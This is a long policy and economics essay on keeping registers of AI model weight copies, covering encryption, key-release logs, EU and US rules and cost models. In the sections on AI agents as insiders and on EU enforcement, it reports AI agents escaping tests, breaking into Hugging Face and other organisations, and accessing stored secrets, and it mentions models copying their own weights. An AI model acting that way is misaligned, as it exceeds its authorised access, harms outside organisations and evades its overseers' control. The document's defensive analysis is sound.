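- **Stored file:** hash of the encrypted file, and any hidden mark it carries
- **Place:** storage cluster 2, data centre B
- **Key:** number 311
- **Responsible person:** one named engineer
- **Approval:** two named people, 11 March
- **Status:** active, with deletion due on 1 September

Hashes also help with the searches RAND recommends at Level 2. Software can search the network for files whose hashes match a version in the register but which are in the wrong place. This would find a copy that a researcher had forgotten, but it would miss a copy with even one byte changed, so it isn't much use against a thief. Searching for any unexpectedly large file would catch more copies, although it could also flag collections of training data.

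The developer then encrypts every stored copy and keeps the keys in a separate system, the key service. When a server needs to load the model, it requests the key and must prove, in a process called attestation, that it is an approved machine running approved software. A chip in the server hashes the software as it starts and signs the hash with a secret that the manufacturer built into the hardware. The key service sends the key only if the signature is valid and the hash is on its list. It also records the time, machine, software and model version in the key-release log.

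Attestation can't fully protect the weights after the decryption key is released. On an ordinary server, an administrator may be able to read the decrypted weights from memory, and the key-release log would look normal. Confidential computing addresses this by decrypting the weights only inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the hardware that the machine's administrators can't read. In a joint paper on confidential inference, Pattern Labs and Anthropic list memory isolation and attestation of the running software among the guarantees for this kind of service.

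RAND requires confidential computing at Level 4, when it is available. In 2024 it warned that the versions for AI chips didn't protect against physical attacks. In RAND's design, the hardware generates the key and never releases it. The developer would then have no key releases to log, and would instead have to record each time staff loaded the weights onto a device.

### One model on 1,000 servers

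Suppose a developer runs the 4-bit model on 1,000 servers, each with an encrypted copy on its own disk. It releases an update every week, and each server keeps the old file until the new one works. At those times there are 2,000 files on the servers alone, as well as backups, test copies and half-finished downloads. Over a year the servers create 52,000 files and delete about the same number. If the register misses 1 in 10,000 of these events, it will end the year with about ten errors:

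104,000 × 1/10,000 ≈ 10.

Each error would look like a missing or unexplained copy of the whole model. At Los Alamos, two such errors helped stop work across the laboratory.

Counting the machines that can decrypt the model is easier than counting the encrypted files. If each key expires after 24 hours, every server has to request a new one each day. Yesterday's key-release log then lists the machines that could use the model yesterday, no matter how many encrypted files there were. This works only if the server's software discards the old key, which is one reason to check the software before releasing a key.

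Staff can compare the log with the approved machines in the register and the machines that the data centre detects on its network. This comparison is called reconciliation. One day's results might be:

| Machines | In the register | In the key-release log | On the network | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 994 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Working normally |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Away for repair, so staff should find out where the disks are |
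| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Switched on but not running the model |
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | A replacement that somebody forgot to register, or an unauthorised machine |
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Unknown, so staff should investigate at once |

The key service gives keys only to machines on its own list, so somebody must have added the last two machines to that list without an approval in the register, or found a way around the check. Different people should manage the register and the key service, because an administrator who could edit both could make their records match.

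Investigating two machines might take a morning. This method works because every machine must request a key from the same service, whereas anyone who can read a file can copy it without making a request. A stray encrypted file still needs to be cleaned up, but it isn't an emergency as long as the key is safe.

The weakness is that an attacker who copies the key from one server can decrypt any file that staff encrypted with it, including one stolen a year earlier. The Navy could replace next month's cipher settings if a list went missing. A developer can re-encrypt the copies it still has, but the old key will still decrypt any copy that a thief already holds.

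Some of RAND's experts also warned about emergency ("break glass") access, which may give someone in the legal or IT department all of a company's encryption keys. The register should list those people alongside the servers.

Keys also make it easier to delete a model. If every stored copy is encrypted and the developer destroys the only key, all the copies become useless at once, including forgotten backups. Two people should destroy the key and sign a record, as the Atomic Energy Commission required when staff burned a Top Secret report. They should probably have to wait a few days first, because a mistake could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Their signatures would show that they destroyed the key, but someone could still have copied it beforehand.

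### Limits on outgoing data

A register can't stop a file from leaving, so RAND combines its rules on copies with limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold them. One option at Level 3 lets researchers run any code on the weights but restricts the amount of output. RAND suggests keeping total output below 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. It also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts.

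These suggestions don't fit together well. For a one-terabyte model, 1 per cent a year is 10 gigabytes, but 50 full quotas add up to 600 gigabytes a year. If a tenth of the weights were useful on their own, as RAND advises developers to assume, 50 colluding researchers could remove that much in two months, while one researcher acting alone would need more than eight years. The quotas are a good defence against a lone thief, but a developer also needs a limit on the total in case an intruder takes over many accounts at once.

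At Level 4, hardware such as low-bandwidth cables would limit all outgoing data to around 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. For a model of 1.56 terabytes, that is 78 gigabytes a year, or about 2,500 bytes per second. A token of English text is roughly four bytes, so the model could send out about 620 tokens, or 460 words, per second. This would be plenty for a team of government analysts but far too little for a service with millions of users.

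The developer could apply the limit to each of its 1,000 servers separately, which would allow 620,000 tokens per second. But an attacker who controlled all of the servers could take a different slice of the weights from each one. Together the slices would make up the whole model in about a week:

1.56 terabytes ÷ (1,000 × 0.078 terabytes per year) = 0.02 years.

This may be one reason RAND's experts debated output limits so heatedly. Some considered them an extremely useful way to prevent theft, while others said they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. The two views may be right for different systems. A public service can instead restrict the type of data, by letting only text leave and raising an alarm over unreadable output, unusually long connections or a sudden increase in volume.

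### The delivery to Los Alamos

Copies that go to a partner, such as Los Alamos, are harder to track. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced a plan to work with Microsoft to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that scientists from Livermore and Sandia would share. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network.

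According to Keating (2026), an OpenAI representative brought the weights to Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. Keating's account appears in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a Vox article that *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes. The laboratory did not describe how the weights arrived.

A hand-carried drive is one of the few copies of a model that a company can track like a numbered document. The drive has a serial number, a single carrier, and a recipient who can sign for it. If it doesn't arrive, the sender and recipient will both know within hours.

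Tracking becomes harder after installation. Someone has to decide whether to wipe the drives, return them or lock them up as a backup, and the supercomputer's storage system may make further copies. A classified network presumably can't contact OpenAI's key service every day, so the laboratory would have to control the keys and keep the log itself. OpenAI's register might then contain only one line about the copy, with the details in a log that OpenAI's staff can't see. The CIA lost track of documents in the 1970s partly because one office didn't know what another had done with them. To avoid this, the two organisations could agree that the laboratory will send OpenAI regular signed reports of how many machines can decrypt the model, and a certificate when it deletes the model.

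### An intruder's copy

The Joint Security Commission's objection to counting paper applies to weights too, because a register leaves out any copy an intruder makes. Key-release logs don't solve this, because if the intruder works from an approved server that has already received the key, the next reconciliation will show no discrepancy.

A register is still useful because it helps a developer reduce the number of places that an intruder can attack. Suppose the developer has weights in 60 places, and each has a 1 in 200 chance per year that an intruder will get in. The chance that at least one intruder succeeds is

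1 − 0.995^60 = 26 per cent.

If the developer removes all but six of the 60 copies, which requires knowing about them first, the chance falls to 3 per cent. The real benefit could be larger, because the security team could protect six places better than 60, or smaller, because attackers would concentrate on the six.

A register can also help staff detect some thefts sooner. An intruder who has stolen an encrypted file needs the key, and requesting it from an unapproved machine leaves a log entry even if the key service refuses. At Level 3, RAND also suggests placing a fake copy of the weights as a decoy on a server that no employee can access, so that any attempt to open it sets off an alarm. Many experts believe such decoys are ineffective, and a careful thief might recognise one. But a decoy costs little, and it should produce few false alarms if staff exclude it from their own searches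 for stray copies.

The register's benefit is clearest after a break-in. Suppose an intruder controlled three servers from 3 to 9 June. The key-release log shows that those servers could decrypt only the 4-bit version for customers, not the version without safeguards that testers use. Network records show that 40 gigabytes, less than 3 per cent of the file, left the servers. The developer can then tell its government and partners that the thief probably does not have a working model. Without these records, it might have to assume that every version had been stolen, much as the Defense Department had to review all 1.5 million documents that Snowden might have taken.

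### AI agents as insiders

RAND designed Level 3 with people such as disgruntled employees and industrial spies in mind. Developers now also give AI agents accounts, tools and long tasks on internal systems, and an agent can misuse that access without any person intending it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, and the independent evaluator METR investigated their behaviour in August. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, which are typically the passwords and keys that programs use to reach other systems. An agent that found the right one might be able to decrypt weights that its own account had no permission to read.

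If an agent works through an engineer's account, the log will show the engineer's name, not the agent's. Each agent therefore needs its own identity, and each log entry should include the agent's task and the person who started it. An agent should not automatically inherit a person's permission to copy weights. Otherwise, RAND's limit of 20 people would do little to restrict copying, because each of them could start hundreds of agents with the same permission.

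Agents also work quickly and at all hours. A daily reconciliation might catch a careless employee, but an agent could request a key, copy a file and delete its traces within minutes. The key service has to refuse a suspicious request immediately, and staff should keep the log where no agent can edit it. Approval by two people is a good safeguard only if both read the request themselves. If each asks an agent to review it, the second approval may add very little.

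### The cost to research

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage takes seriously but argues against "security doomerism", the view that companies can't protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that trying to do so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. If fewer employees can use the weights, fewer can contribute to the project. Brundage believes no leading company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so none could accept a measure that halved the speed of its research or drove its researchers to a rival.

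The Level 3 rules would create extra work for researchers. RAND gives the example of popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally. This software needs full access to the weights, which the rules prohibit, so researchers would have to rewrite their tools or work on an isolated network.

Brundage nevertheless thinks protecting weights is realistic, because they are large and almost nobody needs to read them directly, even at the companies that make them. He wants developers to be highly confident that weights can't leave a data centre unless several people agree. He argues that strict security can coexist with heavy use, citing the private keys that protect internet connections for billions of people, which companies routinely keep safe. The comparison is more encouraging for a finished model that only answers requests than for research, because those keys are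 small and rarely change, while researchers may create new versions of a model every day.

The register itself should cause little delay, since software can record hashes, lineage and key releases in the background. Approvals take longer. If 200 researchers each make two new versions a week and only 20 people may copy weights, each of the 20 has to handle an average of 20 requests a week and would probably start approving them without looking closely. A developer could instead automatically register new versions that stay on the research servers, and require several people's approval only when someone wants to move one elsewhere.

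## What current rules ask of AI developers

European rules come closest to requiring a register of weight copies. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe to protect the models and their physical infrastructure. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how they can do so.

### A registry of places

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), sets out rules on stored weights in an appendix to its safety and security chapter. Developers who sign the code must achieve "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations", where "parameters" means weights. The listed measure is "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored".

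The objective covers copies, but the registry lists only the places where they are stored. A developer might have 40 backups, snapshots and fine-tuned versions on one storage cluster. A register of copies would need 40 entries, but the code's registry could have just one, for the cluster. If a researcher made a 41st copy on the same cluster, the registry would still be correct without a new entry.

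A strict regulator might argue that a company can't account for copies it hasn't listed. The text gives this argument some support, because it treats the appendix as a minimum. But a developer with a complete list of places has done what the measure literally asks, so it would be an overstatement to say that the code requires a register of all stored copies. The rest of the appendix also leaves out most of what per-copy accounting involves:

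| Part of per-copy accounting | What the appendix asks for |
|---|---|
| Where copies are | A registry of all devices and locations |
| An identity for each copy | Nothing |
| A record of each new copy | An alert when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device |
| Who has access | Explicit authorisation of people and software, checked at least every six months |
| Inventory | Regular inspections of sites for unauthorised people or devices, but no count of copies |
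| Proof of destruction | Nothing |

An unmanaged device is one the company doesn't control, such as an employee's own laptop. The alert might have caught the engineer who copied a model to a drive, but it wouldn't go off if someone made an extra copy on an approved server.

Other measures make a copy harder to use. Developers must encrypt weights in transit and in storage "as appropriate", with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip. They may decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't keep its contents. Where appropriate, they must also use confidential computing. The appendix doesn't mention a log of key releases, though a developer with these systems could easily keep one.

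The code covers much the same attackers as RAND's Level 3. Developers have to protect weights at least against insiders and outside groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The code requires developers to limit the number of people with the least restricted access to weights, but unlike RAND it sets no figure. Its definition of an insider is more up to date than RAND's because it includes AI models that try to copy their own weights out of storage. To reduce that risk, developers must run models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments.

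The code's main text, reproduced on an unofficial website in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), also requires developers to make a first report of a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. The five days start when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. A file that is merely unaccounted for probably wouldn't trigger this duty, and a developer with no list of copies may not find out that the file is missing.

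### When the duties end

Developers must maintain these protections throughout a model's life, until they publish its weights or securely delete them. This includes models that customers use through a chat service, because the weights have not left the company, and retired models stored on backup tapes.

The rule on deletion may do more to encourage per-copy accounting than the registry does. A developer that wants to stop protecting an old model has to be able to say truthfully that the model's weights are gone, including any forgotten snapshots. To do that, it needs either a list of the copies or, if it encrypted every copy, proof that it destroyed the only key.

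A model is exempt from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. As with open models, a thief has little reason to steal it, because a better model is available for free. When Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, every less capable closed model became exempt, regardless of how much it had cost to train.

If the best open model is always eight months behind the best closed one, a developer's newest model would lose its protection under the code about eight months after completion, and the company would need to track only its last few models. But it is difficult to decide which of two models is less capable. A closed model might be worse than Kimi K3 at programming and better at designing viruses, and the exemption has no test for that case. The safe reading is that a model qualifies for the exemption only if it is inferior in every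 way that matters for serious harm.

### The code's legal force

The code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have confirmed that companies can use it to show they comply with the Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, which lost control of LLaMA's weights in 2023, is not on the list.

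A company that does not sign the code must still comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must report its own measures to the AI Office, which enforces these rules. The Commission expects the company to explain how those measures ensure compliance, for example by comparing them with the code's, and the company may also receive more requests for information. For companies that sign, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code. Signing does not prove compliance, and a company can withdraw at any time.

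Even signatories do not strictly have to keep the registry. They can replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, as long as they justify the change to the AI Office. A developer could presumably replace the registry of places with a full register of copies, or with a system in which no server can decrypt weights without a fresh key.

The FAQ also said the AI Office would assume good faith if signatories did not have everything in place at once, and gave the cybersecurity measures as an example of work that might take time. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

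### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3 per cent limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

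The EU used the first of these powers within weeks. On 26 August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies had received requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten of the companies with the most advanced models received questions about security. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. The questions partly concerned how the companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

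Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the European Commission can fine a developer for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading reply, and can evaluate the model itself if the answers are inadequate. A developer that doesn't know where its weights are therefore takes a legal risk when it describes its controls to the Commission.

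The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests in October, after AI agents at both companies escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

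Those cases may settle whether the Act's exemption for research covers a company's internal tests, which lawyers dispute. The answer also affects weights. If internal tests are exempt, the Commission might have little power over copies of a model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory, even though that model could be the company's most capable.

### What developers have promised

Developers' own safety frameworks focus on restricting access to weights. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it described requiring two people to authorise access to weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists controls such as minimal access rights, monitoring and independent security audits.

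Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 addresses the tracking of copies indirectly. For each dangerous capability, it recommends security broadly in line with one of RAND's security levels, with Level 3 or above for models that could greatly speed up AI research. RAND's Level 3 includes approving and recording each full copy of a model's weights, but the framework's wording is a looser commitment than adopting every measure in a level.

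None of these descriptions is a public commitment to list every copy. The companies may well do more than they publish, since details of where weights are would help an attacker. They also revise their frameworks often, and unless a law holds them to a promise, they can weaken it as easily as strengthen it.

### Duties to describe security in US law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

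This duty requires developers to describe their security and do what they describe. A developer that says it keeps a register of every copy has to keep one, but if it says only that it encrypts its weights and restricts access to them, it can comply without knowing how many copies exist. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise less, which would make the published framework a poor guide to what the developer does.

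California's rule on reporting thefts is also narrower than the EU code's. It requires developers to report unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and used it quietly, the developer might never have to report it in California, but the EU code would require a report within five days of discovery.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the California model. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours but doesn't add a register.

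President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report who owned and possessed the weights, and how they protected them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A Commerce Department rule issued that month would have required a licence to export the weights of some closed models, which would have given companies a reason to track every copy that crossed a border. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

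As of December 2026, AI developers appear to have no general federal duty to keep a register of model weights. If officials classified a set of weights as Top Secret, the rule for government contractors would be relevant, but its exception for electronic material might remove the need to number each copy.

### What an inspector could verify

Suppose an inspector from the AI Office visits a developer that has registered 12 storage locations. The inspector can check that each location exists, that its files are encrypted and that only authorised accounts can open them. Software can search the company's network for weights stored in unregistered locations. To test the alerts, someone could copy a dummy file to an unmanaged laptop and see whether the security team notices.

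If an inspector finds 45 files of weights at one location, a registry of places can't show whether there should be 45 or 40. With a register of copies, the inspector could check each file against the entries and ask who made any that weren't listed. Neither record would reveal a copy that a thief had already taken out of the building.

*Article 91* lets the European Commission request any information it needs to assess compliance, which presumably includes the registry. Under the Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, it can also demand access to the weights and the infrastructure that hosts them when it evaluates a model.

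Under the same regulation, the Commission can tell a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the Commission's evaluators do, if this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. The rule is reasonable, because a company that could see the tests might train its model to pass them. But it could leave a gap in the log while outsiders have access to the weights, and if a copy later leaked, investigators could not rule the evaluators out. The Commission could keep its own log and give the developer a hash of it each day, so that any later changes to the log could be detected.

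Staff numbers will limit how often anyone checks on developers. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If those 40 did nothing else, there would be about four for each of the ten or so companies that received the security questions. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate models.

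Most of the evidence that companies provide stays confidential. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report that describes all its security measures and how far they match guidance such as RAND's. The signatory submits the report through the European Commission's secure document system. Any public version needs only a high-level description and can leave out details that might weaken security.

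As a result, outsiders can see who has signed the code but not who keeps the registry. No public audit of any developer's records of its weights appears to exist, and the Commission has not announced that any company met or broke the rule. A developer could publish useful evidence without helping thieves, such as an auditor's statement of when the auditor last compared the registry with the network, how many unlisted copies the auditor found, and how long the company took to deal with them.

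## When tracking is worth its cost

An auditor can confirm that a developer's records match its files without knowing whether the records are worth keeping. Tracking is worth its cost if

reduction in expected loss + value of knowing about a loss > running cost + false alarms + slowed work,

with every term in dollars per year.

The expected annual loss is the chance of a theft that year multiplied by the harm one theft would do. Tracking reduces this loss by deterring some thieves, blocking others and revealing forgotten copies that staff can delete. If a theft happens anyway, tracking can help the organisation learn of it sooner or work out more exactly what the thief has. The value of knowing is what the organisation saves as a result.

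Running costs cover the software and the people who maintain the register and take inventories. False alarms make the organisation search for copies that nobody took, and sometimes stop work while it searches. Tracking also slows everyone else's work, for example when a researcher has to wait for permission to move a model. This delay is easy to forget because it doesn't appear in the security budget, but Brundage considers it the main drawback of security at AI companies, ahead of the expense of staff and equipment.

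### An illustrative example

Suppose a developer has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing its best model to a thief, a theft would cost it $1 billion, and tracking costs $5 million a year in total. These figures are only illustrative. The expected loss is

5% × $1 billion = $50 million a year.

If prevention is the only benefit, tracking has to prevent at least a tenth of thefts, because $5 million is a tenth of $50 million.

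A loss of $1 billion is plausible for a leading developer. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, so $1 billion is about 11 days' revenue. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing names states and insiders as threats to the company's proprietary data, and puts the company's expected value at more than $1 trillion. If a theft reduced that value by 1 per cent, shareholders would lose more than $10 billion.

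Changing one figure at a time gives very different answers:

| Annual chance of theft | Loss from a theft | Annual cost of tracking | Share of thefts it must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 billion | $5 million | 10% |
| 1% | $1 billion | $5 million | 50% |
| 0.5% | $1 billion | $5 million | 100% |
| 5% | $100 million | $5 million | 100% |
| 5% | $10 billion | $5 million | 1% |
| 5% | $1 billion | $25 million | 50% |

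Even a measure that works perfectly can waste money if the attack it prevents is unlikely enough. The Joint Security Commission gave the example of shielding computers inside the United States so that spies couldn't pick up their electronic emissions. A review in the early 1990s suggested that intelligence agencies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on this shielding, although spies were very unlikely to try intercepting emissions there.

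The $5 million also has to cover costs that are easy to underestimate. The 2004 halt to work with classified disks cost the sites outside Los Alamos $13.2 million. One false alarm like that every two years would add $6.6 million a year, and tracking would then have to prevent 23 per cent of thefts to break even. Delays can cost even more. If 500 researchers each do work worth $2 million a year and lose 1 per cent of their time to delays, the developer loses $10 million a year, twice its original tracking budget.

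On the other side of the test, knowledge can make up for weak prevention. Suppose tracking prevents only 4 per cent of thefts, which saves $2 million a year. The chance of a theft is still 4.8 per cent, so to cover the remaining $3 million, the records must be worth about $62 million each time a theft happens:

$3 million ÷ 0.048 = $62.5 million.

Tracking costs less than a day's revenue for a company of Anthropic's size. The records would pay for themselves if they showed that a thief had taken only an encrypted file, and the company could therefore avoid shutting down its service for a day.

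### Estimating the chance of a leak

The 5 per cent in the example is a guess. Arvin Quist, a research scientist who became a specialist in classification, tried to work out such probabilities from the number of people who know a secret. According to Quist's *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, apparently written in the early 1990s, the chance that someone will deliberately give the secret to a foreign government is

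*P* = *k* × *N*,

where *N* is the number of people who know it and *k* is the chance that any one of them will betray it. From publicly reported spy cases, Quist put *k* at about 1 in 100,000. If 100 people know the secret, the chance is 1 in 1,000. If 1,000 people know it, the chance is 1 in 100.

Accidents depend on more factors. They usually start when someone who knows a secret includes it by mistake in a paper that is meant to be unclassified. Suppose 100 people each send ten such papers a year to 50 outside readers. Using values from Quist's ranges, 1 paper in 10,000 contains a secret, a reviewer misses 1 secret in 100, and 1 reader in 1,000 passes it to a foreign government. The chance of a damaging accident in a year is then

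100 × 10 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 50 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 20,000.

Doubling either the number of authors or the number of copies each one distributes doubles the risk. Without the reviewer, the risk rises to 1 in 200, five times Quist's figure for deliberate betrayal by the same 100 people.

But these are copies of papers that everyone believes to be harmless, so no register would list them. The formula for deliberate disclosure doesn't include copies, since a spy needs only one. Quist's model is therefore an argument for limiting and recording who can read a secret, but gives little support to counting the authorised copies.

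The straight-line formula is reasonable only while *k* × *N* is small. With 200,000 people it gives an impossible probability of 2. If people act independently, the correct formula is 1 − (1 − *k*)^*N*. Both formulas give about 1 per cent for 1,000 people, but for 100,000 people the correct one gives 63 per cent and the straight-line one gives 100 per cent. But people do not always act independently. John Walker built his spy ring from friends and relatives, so the chance that one of them would spy depended heavily on the others.

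Opportunities for careless conversation can grow much faster than the number of people who know a secret. A group of 100 contains 4,950 pairs who might be overheard discussing it, and a group of 1,000 contains 499,500, about 100 times as many. Dividing the 1,000 people into ten isolated groups of 100 reduces the number of pairs to 49,500. Quist accepted that the growth must slow in very large projects, because nobody meets 10,000 colleagues.

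The constants are also very rough, and Quist thought they might be accurate to within a factor of ten. The value of *k* comes from reported cases of spies who were caught, so it leaves out the successful ones. It also has no stated time period, although a person who knows a secret for 20 years has more chances to betray it than one who knows it for a month. The definition of a leak matters even more. Quist wrote that *k* might be 10 to 100 times higher if every leak to the press in Washington counted.

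This uncertainty can change whether tracking model weights is worth its cost. Suppose 2,000 employees can read a model's weights, and access records help the developer reduce that number to 20, the limit RAND suggested for people who can make copies. If the potential loss is $1 billion, the reduction is worth about $20 million a year at Quist's value of *k*. That falls to about $2 million if *k* is ten times lower, which is less than the $5 million cost of tracking, and rises to about $180 million if *k* is ten times higher.

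AI companies may well be at the higher end. Quist's figure is for people with security clearances, and Brundage argues that AI companies can't require clearances for everyone because they depend on many foreign researchers. Quist's model also omits outside hackers, who can steal information without knowing an employee. There is no comparable figure for AI agents with access to the weights.

### A ceiling on security spending

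Even with a known probability, a developer still has to decide how much to spend. The best-known answer comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In their model, *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds without any additional security. *L* is the harm from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks, so the expected loss is *v* × *L*. If the company spends *z* on additional security, the chance of success falls to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the company gains

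[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*.

The company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by only one dollar. Suppose additional security reduces the $50 million expected loss in the example to

50 ÷ (1 + 0.08*z*),

with all figures in millions of dollars. Spending $12.5 million halves the expected loss to $25 million, for a total cost of $37.5 million. Spending $25 million reduces the expected loss further, to $16.7 million, but the total cost rises to $41.7 million. The best amount here is $12.5 million, a quarter of the original expected loss.

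Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves for the effect of spending:

- *v* ÷ (α*z* + 1)^β, which includes the example above;
- *v*^(α*z* + 1).

In both families, α measures how effective the spending is, as does β in the first. For every curve in both, the best amount to spend is less than 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. In the example, that ceiling is about $18.4 million, though a measure that costs less may still be worthless. The ceiling applies to all additional security, so the money for a register would have to come from the same budget as guards, encryption and staff vetting.

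The result depends on the assumptions that a company cares only about average losses, faces a single threat over a single period, and can reduce an attack's chance of success but not the chance that one occurs. It also depends on new security having no fixed cost, which is unrealistic for a register that engineers have to build before it records anything. Most importantly for AI, Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. They noted that a company trying to avoid a very large loss would be willing to spend more.

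The 37 per cent ceiling doesn't hold for every curve that meets Gordon and Loeb's mathematical conditions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed some that justify spending up to 50 per cent of the expected loss and, after relaxing one technical condition, others that justify nearly 100 per cent. These curves describe threats that a company can eliminate, or almost eliminate, for a known price. One example might be a stray copy of the weights on a single laptop, which the company could remove. Willemson also pointed out that nobody had shown that either of Gordon and Loeb's original families of curves fits real security spending.

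Later models relax other assumptions. The original Gordon-Loeb model is static and keeps its inputs constant, while *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) allows for attacks that arrive in clusters. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the attacker responds to the defender's actions. If either discovery or repair is cheap enough, the defender does best to invest until an attack is no longer worthwhile. At intermediate costs, the defender may invest in both discovery and repair and still face attacks. In one case, the expected time that the system is compromised falls from 0.5 to 0.204 units, but one opportunity in three still ends in a compromise.

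That model supports quick detection, although its results may be too optimistic for stolen weights. A developer can repair the weakness a thief used but can't get the file back.

### Five million documents or 50 files

The number of copies can decide the matter before anyone estimates a probability. Santa Fe Operations held about 5.2 million Secret documents in 1953. At 98 minutes each, the annual handling time that a contractor later gave the Joint Security Commission, they would have taken

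5.2 million × 98 minutes ≈ 8.5 million hours,

or about 4,100 work-years of 2,080 hours. That is roughly one in eight of the people who worked for the office and its contractors. A developer that spent 98 hours a year on each of 50 stored copies of its weights, 60 times as long per copy, would need only

50 × 98 hours = 4,900 hours,

or about 2.4 work-years.

If a work-year costs $200,000, tracking the documents costs $820 million a year, or about $158 per document, and tracking the weights costs about $480,000 a year. If 1 document in 9,000 would otherwise go missing each year, and tracking prevented every loss, the document system would break even only if the average loss cost about $1.4 million. Losing some Secret documents would surely have cost that much, but most of those missing in 1953 had probably just been misfiled.

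The comparison makes tracking weights look like less work than it is, because it includes only the 50 stored copies and not the files on servers. The 1,000 servers in the earlier example may hold 2,000 files during an update, and staff would need another 94 work-years to spend 98 hours on each. A developer therefore has to use software to track the files on servers.

### What makes a secret worth tracking

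Whether tracking is worth its cost depends on six conditions. The running cost depends on the number of copies and how much of the recording can be automated. How much tracking reduces expected loss depends on the value of each copy and whether a thief could get the same information more easily another way. The value of knowing what happened to a copy depends on whether anyone acts on the records and whether the secret is still valuable when they do.

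| Condition | Secret documents from the 1950s to the 1990s | Weights of a leading closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Few copies | No, there were millions | Yes in storage, no on servers |
| High value per copy | Only for some | Yes, each holds the whole model |
| Automatic recording | No, clerks did most of it | Mostly, through storage and key-release logs |
| No easier route to the same information | No, people could remember, discuss or photograph it | Partly |
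| A response that uses the record | Often missing | Possible, if staff prepare one |
| A secret that stays valuable long enough | Often, for years | For months, so checks must be frequent |

Weights meet most of these conditions better than documents do, but a developer could still fail several of them. The developer can more easily keep the number of copies low during training. *CloakLM* notes that training usually takes place on uniform, purpose-built clusters that the developer controls more tightly. Once the model is running on rented machines, the developer may depend on other companies' logs. Tracking is therefore likely to be cheapest and most reliable before release, when the model may also be most valuable to a rival.

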